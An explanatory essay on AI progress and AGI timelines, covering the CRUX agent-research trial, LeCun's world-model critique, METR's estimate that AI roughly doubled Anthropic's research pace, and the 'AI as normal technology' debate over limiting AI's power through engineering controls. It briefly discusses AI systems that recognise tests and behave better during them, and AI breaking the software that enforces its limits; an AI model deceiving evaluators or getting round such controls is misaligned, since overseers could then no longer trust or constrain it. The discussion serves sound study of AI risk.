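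The comparison suits a chatbot that answers questions from what people have already written better than it suits a new proof. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* reproduces Alpöge's account of his work on the hypothesis, in which he says he steered the work to the right setting and Claude then "far outpaced" him. Human mathematicians also recombine techniques from published mathematics, so a defender of the comparison couldn't separate a social technology from a mind by saying that Claude did so. Besides training models on text, developers now reward them for succeeding at tasks and connect them to tools, so a model can run an experiment and see the result. Researchers can test whether it then revises its ideas sensibly.

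### Uneven abilities

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* (2026) that AI's abilities are "jagged", meaning excellent on some problems and surprisingly poor on similar ones. A person who does well in a hard mathematics exam can almost certainly do a child's homework, but she argues that we can't safely infer the same about AI. Exams written for people are also designed for candidates who have not memorised a large part of the internet.

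Her examples show several ways a score can mislead. Researchers at Apple added an irrelevant detail to school arithmetic problems, such as a remark that five of the kiwis someone had picked were rather small, and every model they tested did substantially worse. GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones, which suggests that it had seen the earlier problems. An image classifier from 2018 seemed to recognise malignant skin lesions, but had partly learned to detect rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions.

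These examples are now old, and part of the argument no longer holds in 2026, because memorisation can't explain a proof that nobody had written before. But models' abilities are still uneven. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that models had still not mastered a test of trick questions called SimpleBench, even as they approached the maximum scores on much more technical tests in software engineering. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. Sutskever now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, so he presumably doesn't think the problem is permanent.

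The unevenness of AI abilities affects when AGI arrives more than when AI becomes dangerous. AGI has to do nearly all cognitive work, so its arrival depends on the abilities that improve last. A system that is excellent at breaking into computers is already dangerous, even if it is too poor at tasks like counting objects to qualify as AGI.

### The CRUX test of open-ended research

The CRUX project gives AI agents long, realistic tasks and has people study what the agents do. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) describes its first trial, in which an agent built and published an iPhone app with almost no help. The project then turned to AI research, where results are much harder to score.

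Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public, so the agents couldn't look up or remember the answers. One question was about the structure and controllability of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data reaching models that work on tables has shifted. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, rented processors for experiments, and access to the open web. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

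They rejected both. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on shifting data scored 1.

The agents' engineering was good. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help only on logistics. This surprised the CRUX team, because nine of the eleven collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The reviewers also liked the agents' opening hypotheses, which resembled the reviewers' own early ideas.

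The trouble started when those ideas produced bad results. The agent working on personas had set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and discarded them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It then wrote a paper arguing that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist, with 110 hours left before its original deadline. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called the reasoning a "proof by example" fallacy.

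An AI reviewer built into the system read successive drafts and never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and they spent less than half of their model budgets. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's nine-page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. When the team repeated the question about shifting data with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same faults reappeared, although that agent spent its entire $3,000 budget in just over two days.

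The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers had also already answered the same questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Still, the reviewers mainly criticised the AI's judgement, which more time or money would probably not have fixed, and the faults were too blatant for reviewer bias to be a likely explanation. The result is good evidence about the agents of mid-2026 but weaker evidence about those of 2027.

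#### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with a clear test of success and its abilities on open-ended ones. The likely cause is how models are trained. A computer can check a proof or run a program against its tests in seconds, so a developer can have a model attempt millions of problems and reward each success. There is no such check for whether a model has chosen a good experiment. Even a badly designed experiment produces numbers, and an expert may need days to recognize that they are meaningless.

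The Riemann proof involved both kinds of work. Proof-checking software accepted its 17 million lines of code. According to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł objected that the proof doesn't explain why the hypothesis is true. When OpenAI published a large batch of mathematical results that October, Marcus (2026) wrote in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* that he couldn't tell whether they were a real step towards AGI or depended entirely on automatic checking, because OpenAI had not disclosed its method or its failure rate.

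How long the gap lasts depends largely on whether AI can learn to judge open-ended work. If it can, developers can reward models for good judgement much as they now reward correct proofs. CRUX's AI reviewers give some evidence that it can, since they noticed the serious faults, though they buried them among trivial ones. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive. Giving the same reviewers the two human papers would be a simple way to check whether they can tell good work from bad.

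Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, thinks the gap offers little protection. He argues that the methods behind the Riemann proof should extend to anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. The CRUX team partly agrees. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, they expect rapid gains on measurable goals such as efficiency, but doubt that these would add up to explosive progress.

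### What might be missing

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award in 2018 and was Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models lack a world model, a system that predicts what the world will be like after a given action. He now heads AMI Labs, a company that is trying to build one. A machine with a world model can plan by predicting the results of several actions and choosing the one that brings it closest to its goal. A waiter with a full tray does this when he turns round to push a door open with his back. LeCun said in Seoul in October that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or foresee the consequences of actions (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). In an earlier talk, transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he also listed consistent memory, planning and reasoning among the things AI still needs.

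LeCun supports his view with some arithmetic, which IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* sets out. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, at about three bytes each. That comes to between 60 and 90 terabytes, which LeCun rounds to 100, and is nearly all the text publicly available online. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes a second through the optic nerves:

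16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 MB ≈ 115 terabytes

A small child has seen about as much data as the largest language models are trained on, and LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

The calculation is correct, but it proves less than he suggests. What a child sees changes little from one second to the next, so most of those terabytes are redundant. Children born blind learn to reason without any visual data. The leading companies also now train models on images as well as text, so a limit on models trained only on text would not necessarily apply to their products.

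Of the abilities LeCun says AI lacks, reasoning is the one where progress in 2026 has most weakened his claim, at least where a computer can check the answer. LeCun acknowledges this to some extent. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, quotes him as saying that AI replays accumulated human knowledge except in mathematics and software. Those are large exceptions, and sceptics did not generally predict them.

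LeCun's claims about the physical world have held up better. After Musk welcomed the Riemann proof as superintelligence, LeCun pointed out that no car could yet drive itself anywhere in all conditions, a skill most 17-year-olds learn in about 20 hours of practice, and that no robot came close to matching an eight-year-old. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) includes one reply noting that the 17-year-old had also had 17 years of training, and another noting that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. Slow progress in robotics would delay AGI only if AGI is defined to include physical work.

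Learning on the job is a more serious gap, because nearly every occupation requires it. Researchers at Epoch AI had leading models play a complex board game 30 times and let them keep notes on what they learned from each game. Kirgis and colleagues report that the models did not improve. This deficiency could delay AGI under every definition that forecasters use, and no result in mathematics is evidence about whether models can overcome it.

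Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, takes the opposite view. In a post quoted in Hindustan Times' *Meta’s AI chief talks about superintelligence, even as Muse models trail rivals*, he argues that AI is now held back by a lack of context, know-how and knowledge of each field, rather than a lack of raw intelligence. He expects models to automate all of AI research soon. CRUX counts against his argument, because its agents had read the literature and had clear instructions but still chose poor experiments. Wang and LeCun both have money at stake. Meta markets its models as being on the way to superintelligence, and LeCun's AMI Labs has raised more than $1 billion for a different approach, according to Brown University (2026).

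Even if LeCun is right that language models are a dead end, AGI could still come soon. His own company might succeed, or a rival might add a world model to a language model. To conclude that AGI is decades away, a forecaster also has to argue that the missing pieces will take decades to find, and LeCun's case against language models doesn't show that.

### Incoherent, distant and harmless are separate claims

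Sceptics often have to defend claims they never made, because people treat three separate ideas as one: that AGI is an incoherent goal, that it is far off, and that AI is harmless.

Farrell rejects the usual picture of AGI and thinks AI is already doing damage. In *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*, he argues that speculation about AGI helped inspire DOGE, Musk's project to cut back the US federal bureaucracy, which used language models for open-ended government work, "often very badly". Powerful AI could still be near even if AGI is an incoherent goal, because particular abilities can arrive abruptly. Yudkowsky notes that a week before the Riemann proof, forecasters expected one in 2035.

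LeCun thinks human-level AI is a sensible enough goal to build a company around, but that the industry is taking the wrong approach to it. He also thinks AI is safe. He told reporters in Seoul that an AI takeover was science fiction, that building AI under proper safety standards was safer than building jet aircraft, and that AI would improve gradually across many fields, with no sudden leap to something that could dominate people. These reasons don't depend on AGI being distant, and an engineer who expected it in 2028 could give them too. If progress turned out to be sudden, LeCun would lose one of his main reasons for thinking AI is safe, even if he were right about world models.

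Even if AGI is distant, today's systems aren't necessarily safe. In the same year that CRUX's agents failed to write a passable conference paper, other agents broke into the computers of outside companies.

Mitchell observes that how people picture AI affects how they want to regulate it. Someone who sees a tool will think of the rules for medical devices or cars, while someone who sees an agent that might go rogue will consider limits on the computing power used to train it. The first approach can be at least as strict as the second, since regulators can demand evidence that a medical device is safe before anyone may sell it. A person who thinks AGI is a myth could consistently want the same requirement for chatbots.

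## Is AI now speeding up its own development?

AI is probably speeding up its own development, at least at Anthropic, though people still direct the research there. In November 2026 METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that Anthropic's own AI accounted for most of the extra speed. CRUX's agents failed to produce an acceptable paper, but a model that can't do a researcher's job can still speed up her work by writing her code, running her experiments and letting her try ten ideas in the time she used to spend on one.

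In recursive self-improvement, AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human work. METR did not find this at Anthropic, but even partial automation matters for predicting when AGI might arrive. Many forecasts extend a past rate of progress, so if better AI raises that rate, every later milestone arrives sooner than forecast. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) cites economic models in which automated research compresses many years of progress into months.

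### How the loop works

A company uses its best model to help with research, and the research produces a better model sooner. That model helps more, so the next one may arrive sooner still. Whether the time between models keeps shrinking depends on how much each new model speeds up research and how much harder the next improvement is to find.

Suppose each round of AI development produces a model that doubles the speed of research, and the first round takes 12 months. If each improvement takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second round lasts 9 months (12 × 1.5 ÷ 2), the third just under 7 and the fourth about 5. In theory, an unlimited number of rounds would fit into four years. If each improvement instead takes three times as much work as the last, the second round lasts 18 months and the third 27. Progress then slows, even though AI is helping more each time.

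Research also involves waiting. Suppose half the time on a project goes to training runs and experiments that no assistant can hurry. If AI makes the other half 12 times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 12) ≈ 1.85

and even an infinitely fast researcher could only double the pace. Computing power limits how many experiments a company can run at once, and it could also run short of training data or of ideas that are easy to find.

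These limits can shift. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and a researcher with good judgement wastes fewer experiments. Better models also bring in revenue that companies can spend on more chips. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. But companies can't buy more chips until those chips have been made.

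METR had reason to expect little change in Anthropic's overall pace because of diminishing returns and the dependence on computing power. According to METR's summary, a marked acceleration would probably require an unusually large increase in some other input, which could be AI labour.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and on 5 November METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to the report, as quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training methods and computing power, staff surveys, records of code output, documents about research that AI had done alone, and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered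 too sensitive.

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The estimate includes three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Anthropic had earlier published a lower figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR attributes the difference to the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

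#### Why METR credits AI

METR estimated that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It is confident that training compute, the computing power used to train models, was not the cause. Anthropic's use of it was growing, but no faster than before. Other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted.

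The timing also fits, since progress sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code unaided for hours at a time. One researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions "entirely because people can spam 10 ideas at Claude". Timing is fairly weak evidence on its own, because companies change many things in the same few months. Epoch AI found an earlier acceleration across the industry in three of its four measures, at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, expanded reinforcement learning and let models use more computing power to answer each question. A change in training methods can therefore make progress faster without AI doing any of the research.

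Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly helped people with their research and seldom made fully autonomous contributions, though there were signs that such contributions would soon matter more. Rodriguez reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude did almost none of the company's research work from start to finish in early 2026 and about a quarter by August, under human supervision. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said METR's view was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Anthropic's figures are compatible with that view, because a quarter of the work could include many routine projects but few of the most important ideas.

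METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, data, and computing power for training and experiments, and found none likely to stop further progress in the next 12 months. It is not confident in this finding, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

The result also bears on Anthropic's promise to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI sped up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic reported a speedup of less than two times, and METR calculated 1.97 from the company's private numbers. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic has since stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it has passed the twofold threshold, judging by its current pace and what it expects from its next models.

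### How far the evidence can be trusted

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially valuable and would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable motive for keeping methods secret, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the 80% figure.

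METR's independence makes its assessment somewhat more credible. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free use of their models. METR's team did not fully agree about the Anthropic evidence, and McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

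The philosopher Toby Ord has challenged the part that outsiders can see. Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, Ord finds that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast. This is compatible with METR's finding about computing power, since a total that grows steadily can still include one unusually large run. Ord's figure is inside METR's overall range but just below the confidence interval for the index. That interval measures statistical noise around a trend line and can't show whether a straight line was the right choice.

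METR repeated its analysis with different tests, models and statistical methods, and almost every version gave a figure of about two. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion and were just what Anthropic had left unredacted. Only people who have seen the redacted pages can tell whether he is right. A range of about 1.4 to 2 is a fair reading of the public evidence.

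Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. The company may have been catching up after an unusually slow period from 2023 to 2025, in which case the doubling reflects a low starting rate. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result when he checked it against public data, but he ended up convinced by it.

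The index consists of tasks that are easy to mark, so it could overstate progress on the open-ended work that CRUX's agents failed at. It may also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR observed that AI's scores on mathematics tests did not start rising much faster in the period when AI began solving Millennium Prize Problems.

### What staff say about their own speed

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff who used the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treats this as very weak evidence, because respondents put little effort into their answers and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same factor. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised the company's staff survey for its sample size, the framing of its questions and their lack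 of detail.

METR's distrust of self-reports goes back to a trial it ran in 2025, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took them 19% longer with AI. The trial used tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much AI helps programmers now, but it does show how badly people can misjudge their own speed.

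Misjudgement of that size would not explain the gap between a 12-fold gain for individuals and a doubling for the company. The programmers thought tasks took 0.8 times as long with AI, but they took 1.19 times as long. Correcting for that error, which is about 1.5-fold, would only reduce the 12-fold gain to 8-fold. Most of the remaining gap could come from work that AI doesn't speed up, as in the earlier example where half of a project's time went to training runs.

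Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter test for such claims. If the gain were truly fourfold, Anthropic would be just as happy for its technical staff to have no AI but work four times as fast at everything, including meetings as well as coding. The post considered a gain that large very unlikely at the time.

Enthusiasm is less likely to distort records of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before AI, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that under standard economic assumptions the increase implies that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. Some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation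 assumes that a line of code is as useful as it used to be, which is doubtful if AI writes longer code than people do.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's data also show an acceleration, but the company gives most of the credit to something other than automation. In November 2026 it published OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discloses how well successive models predict text. Pretraining is the stage at which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text, before developers train it to follow instructions or carry out tasks. The measure, called log-perplexity or loss, is

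loss = −average of ln(p)

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code, which it keeps out of their training data.

| Model | Loss | Typical probability given to the correct token | Ability OpenAI links to this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
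| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | About 50% | Unknown |

The third column gives each loss as a probability, assuming the losses use natural logarithms. The gains look small, but OpenAI argues that major abilities appeared at levels nobody had predicted.

OpenAI's plot shows the loss falling much faster in 2026. thezvi notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years before, and that the loss then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. OpenAI's models also improved a great deal during the flat years, but mostly through later stages of training, which the loss doesn't measure, so the curve exaggerates the change in OpenAI's overall pace. The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed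 how it divides text into tokens after GPT-4, which can alter the loss without any change in ability, and it acknowledges that the test set is small. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact.

OpenAI attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and a smaller part to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of its latest models. METR's estimate for Anthropic was 80%. The gap may reflect a real difference between the companies or a difference in what they measured, since Anthropic's index covers all stages of training and OpenAI's loss covers only the first. Either way, OpenAI's record is good evidence that progress has sped up but weak evidence that AI is the reason.

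Pachocki thinks AI's role in its own development could grow abruptly. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year when a model with a loss of about 0.76 began solving one after another. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries about pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027. Pretraining suits AI better than most research because the loss gives a clear score for each new idea. But testing an idea about training, unlike checking a proof, requires an experiment, and an idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one. If AI produced many ideas at once, a shortage of chips could therefore delay testing them.

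### Where the 1.7-fold estimate comes from

The AI Futures Project models how AI speeds up its own development, so it needed to know how much of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI. METR's central estimates were that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. From these, Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. That figure follows if the causes of the speedup multiply, since 2 to the power of 0.8 is about 1.74. If they add, the figure is 1.8.

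The uncertainty in METR's estimates carries over to the figures calculated from them. With the AI share fixed at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes roughly 1.2 to 2.4, and Ord's 1.4 becomes 1.3. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. He now says he was seriously wrong, but if Ord's figure is correct, his forecast was about right.

A 1.7-fold increase in the overall pace is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive. If half of a project's time goes to training runs that AI can't speed up, people have to do the other half almost six times as fast for the whole project to move 1.7 times as fast.

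The estimate led the group to move its forecast for a superhuman AI researcher up to 2027, for two reasons. The simpler one is that a faster pace finishes the remaining research sooner, even if the pace never rises again. Research that would have taken two years at Anthropic's old rate takes one at the new rate.

The second concerns the feedback loop itself. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model, in significant part because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. METR's result puts AI's contribution about five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, which contradicts this assumption. The group expects that if AI already helps this much while people still lead the research, the feedback will be stronger as AI takes over more of the work. The group also uses a lower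 estimate of 1.2 for May 2026, which partly offsets this by ruling out many of the simulated futures with the steepest growth.

### Evidence that would show the loop continuing or stalling

If Anthropic's pace settled at twice the old rate, that would be a large one-off gain. In a continuing loop, the multiple should keep rising without a matching rise in staff or computing power. The AI Futures Project's estimates rose from 1.2 in May 2026 to 1.7 in November. Another estimate near 1.7 in May 2027 would suggest that AI's help had levelled off, while 2.5 or 3 would suggest that the feedback was still getting stronger.

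More models about the size of Mythos would help settle Ord's objection, because if the jump was a one-off, later scores should rise at closer to the old rate. An equally thorough assessment of OpenAI or Google would show whether Anthropic was merely catching up. McCandlish said in November that Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis, which would be most useful if it included some of the evidence missing from METR's.

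If the loop of AI speeding up its own development were stalling, the first sign would probably be higher costs. Anthropic might spend far more on AI agents and have them run many more experiments while its models' test scores rose no faster. Researchers might wait longer for chips, or find that each new idea improved the models less than the last. Claude's share of the research is a poor indicator by itself. It could rise from a quarter to three-quarters without speeding up the research if the remaining quarter contained the difficult decisions.

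The most direct test would adapt METR's 2025 trial to a frontier laboratory. The company would withhold its newest model from randomly chosen research projects for a month, then compare their results with those of its other projects. Competitive pressure makes this unlikely, because the test would slow some of the company's own work. A public substitute is the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible. According to METR's *Notes*, its researchers have sorted the improvements into those made by people and those made by AI agents. Anyone can inspect the records, but an idea that speeds up training for a small model may not do so for a large one.

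## How fast would very capable AI change society, and where would danger arise first?

Very capable AI would probably take years, perhaps decades, to change how most people work, because most organisations have to deal with customers, regulators and old software before they can reorganise their work. Anthropic may have doubled the pace of its own research within a year, but it controls its models, computers and staff. The gravest dangers could arise before AI is widely adopted, because they could come from a developer testing a new model or a few criminals using one.

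The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slow change in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to become as important as electricity or the internet, but over decades. Their arguments about the economy and safety are largely separate, and they accept that a reader could agree with one and not the other.

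### Why effects lag behind abilities

New methods, such as the large language model, can quickly expand what AI can do, but organisations gain little until someone builds a product, people learn to use it, and the organisations change their routines. If a model can draft contracts, for example, a software company must still connect it securely to a law firm's documents, and the lawyers must learn which drafts to trust. The firm may also have to change how it charges, since a firm that bills by the hour gains little from saving hours.

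Turning a method into a product is slowest where mistakes can cause serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human after a few hours of playing against itself. Driverless cars also improve by driving and learning from the results, but this took over two decades because no company could safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road to learn from their errors. Rules and liability add to the caution. Cruise fell behind its competitor Waymo partly because it lost its licence, and a doctor who let a chatbot make her diagnoses would risk a malpractice suit.

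Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that these brakes sometimes fail. The algorithms that choose what people see on social media spread with little restraint, partly because it is very hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm. Some future uses of AI will be more like social media than cars in this respect.

Even where mistakes do little harm, much of the knowledge in an organisation is not written down, so an AI can't learn it by reading. New knowledge about medicines or economic policy often requires experiments on people, which societies rightly limit.

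None of this assumes that AI will stop improving. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor told readers not to become more sympathetic to their view after a disappointing new model, or less sympathetic after a breakthrough. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is therefore not evidence against their view. Only evidence about what people do with AI could strongly support or weaken it, and that evidence arrives slowly.

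### Why factories took forty years to benefit from electricity

Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station in New York in 1882, but electricity had little visible effect on productivity until the early 1920s, nearly 40 years later. The economic historian Paul David explained the delay in a 1990 paper. Buteau's *new technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* applies David's explanation to the similar puzzle about AI.

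In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. The machines had to stand where the belts could reach them, whatever order the work was done in. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a large motor but kept the shafts and belts, so they gained little. The big gains came after engineers gave each machine its own motor, which let owners arrange machines along a production line in a building designed for it. Owners also had to hire and train differently because workers had more freedom in the new factories. Owners learned to run the factories mostly by trial and error.

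A company that adds a chatbot to an unchanged process is much like the owner who replaced only the engine. But 40 years is a poor forecast for AI, because part of that delay was physical. Electricity needed power stations and wires, and an owner with a sound building had good reason to keep using it. AI reaches offices through the internet connections they already have. A new accountancy firm could also organise itself around AI from the start and take customers from older firms before they reorganise. The example still shows that a technology can be obviously useful for decades before most organisations know how to use it well.

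### Capability, power and control

Narayanan and Kapoor base their safety argument on a distinction between capability, meaning what an AI can do, and power, meaning its ability to change the world around it. They accept that AI's capabilities may keep growing indefinitely but deny that its power must grow with them, since an AI that understands banking perfectly can't move money until someone gives it access to an account. They would concentrate on limiting AI's power. Many people who fear superintelligence concentrate instead on giving it the right goals, because they expect it to gain power whatever its owners do.

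They take most of their methods from ordinary engineering. For example, a company whose AI handles invoices could let it prepare payments but not add new suppliers, a practice called least privilege in computer security. A circuit breaker could halt all payments if the day's total passed a limit. If the system malfunctioned, a fail-safe would send every invoice to a human clerk. Auditors could test the system before the company used it and at intervals afterwards, and a delay before each payment became final would let staff reverse mistakes. The company could do all this without knowing anything about the AI's goals.

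Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to have to approve every action an AI system takes. They expect reviewers would soon approve everything automatically, or companies that required approval would lose business to less careful competitors. They think companies will mostly adopt sensible controls for commercial reasons, with regulation filling the gaps. They also expect badly behaved systems to fail early. For example, a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had asked for them quickly would be sent back for repair long before anyone let it manage a factory.

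That last argument works less well for a system that can recognise a test and behave better during it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an important engineering problem and expect better AI to help people detect it. They also exclude military AI from their argument because so much of it is secret.

*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique published in 2026, disputes the separation between capability and power. It argues that the most powerful people hire clever people, though they may not be the cleverest themselves, and that a capable AI could do the same. The critique also rejects Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who are using AI. The chess champion Garry Kasparov promoted human-computer teams from 1998 and argued for years that they beat the best computers. According to the critique, the human has added nothing to these teams since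 about 2013.

Narayanan and Kapoor regard chess as a special case because speed matters so much in it. Predicting protein shapes is a better counterexample, since human researchers had plenty of time and still reached only about 40% accuracy, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%. Limits on what an AI is permitted to do can work even when it is smarter than its supervisor, just as a brilliant bank clerk can't approve a loan above her limit. But the limits depend on the software that enforces them, which is a serious weakness when the AI is unusually good at breaking into computers.

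### What Narayanan and Kapoor have since changed

In their 2025 guide, they corrected the impression that "normal" meant mundane. They pointed out that the popularity of AI companions, and the harm some people suffered after chatbots flattered their delusions, had surprised almost everyone. They also acknowledged in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI learned to improve itself. At the time they thought researchers were nowhere close to achieving this, and that the obstacles outside the laboratory would remain even if they did.

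In May 2026, AI as Normal Technology's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* made explicit that the argument from slow adoption concerns jobs and the economy. An attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to change, so for misuse Narayanan and Kapoor rely on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on society's resilience.

By November their emphasis had changed further. With Rishi Bommasani they founded a nonprofit, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, and put measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement first on its research agenda. Kapoor and colleagues still doubt most forecasts of explosive progress, but they want early warning if the forecasts are right. They also write that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change", whereas the 2025 essay said that keeping control of AI did not require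 drastic policy interventions. The statements are compatible, because the first concerns reforming institutions and the second concerns restricting AI, but Kapoor and colleagues now trust existing institutions less. Their central claim about the pace of change is the same.

### Is AI spreading unusually fast?

By one measure, generative AI has spread much faster than the personal computer. Two years after the first mass-market product, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, compared with 20% who had adopted PCs three years after the first mass-market PC. But using a free website once is much easier than buying a PC. Most of the 40% used AI rarely, and it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

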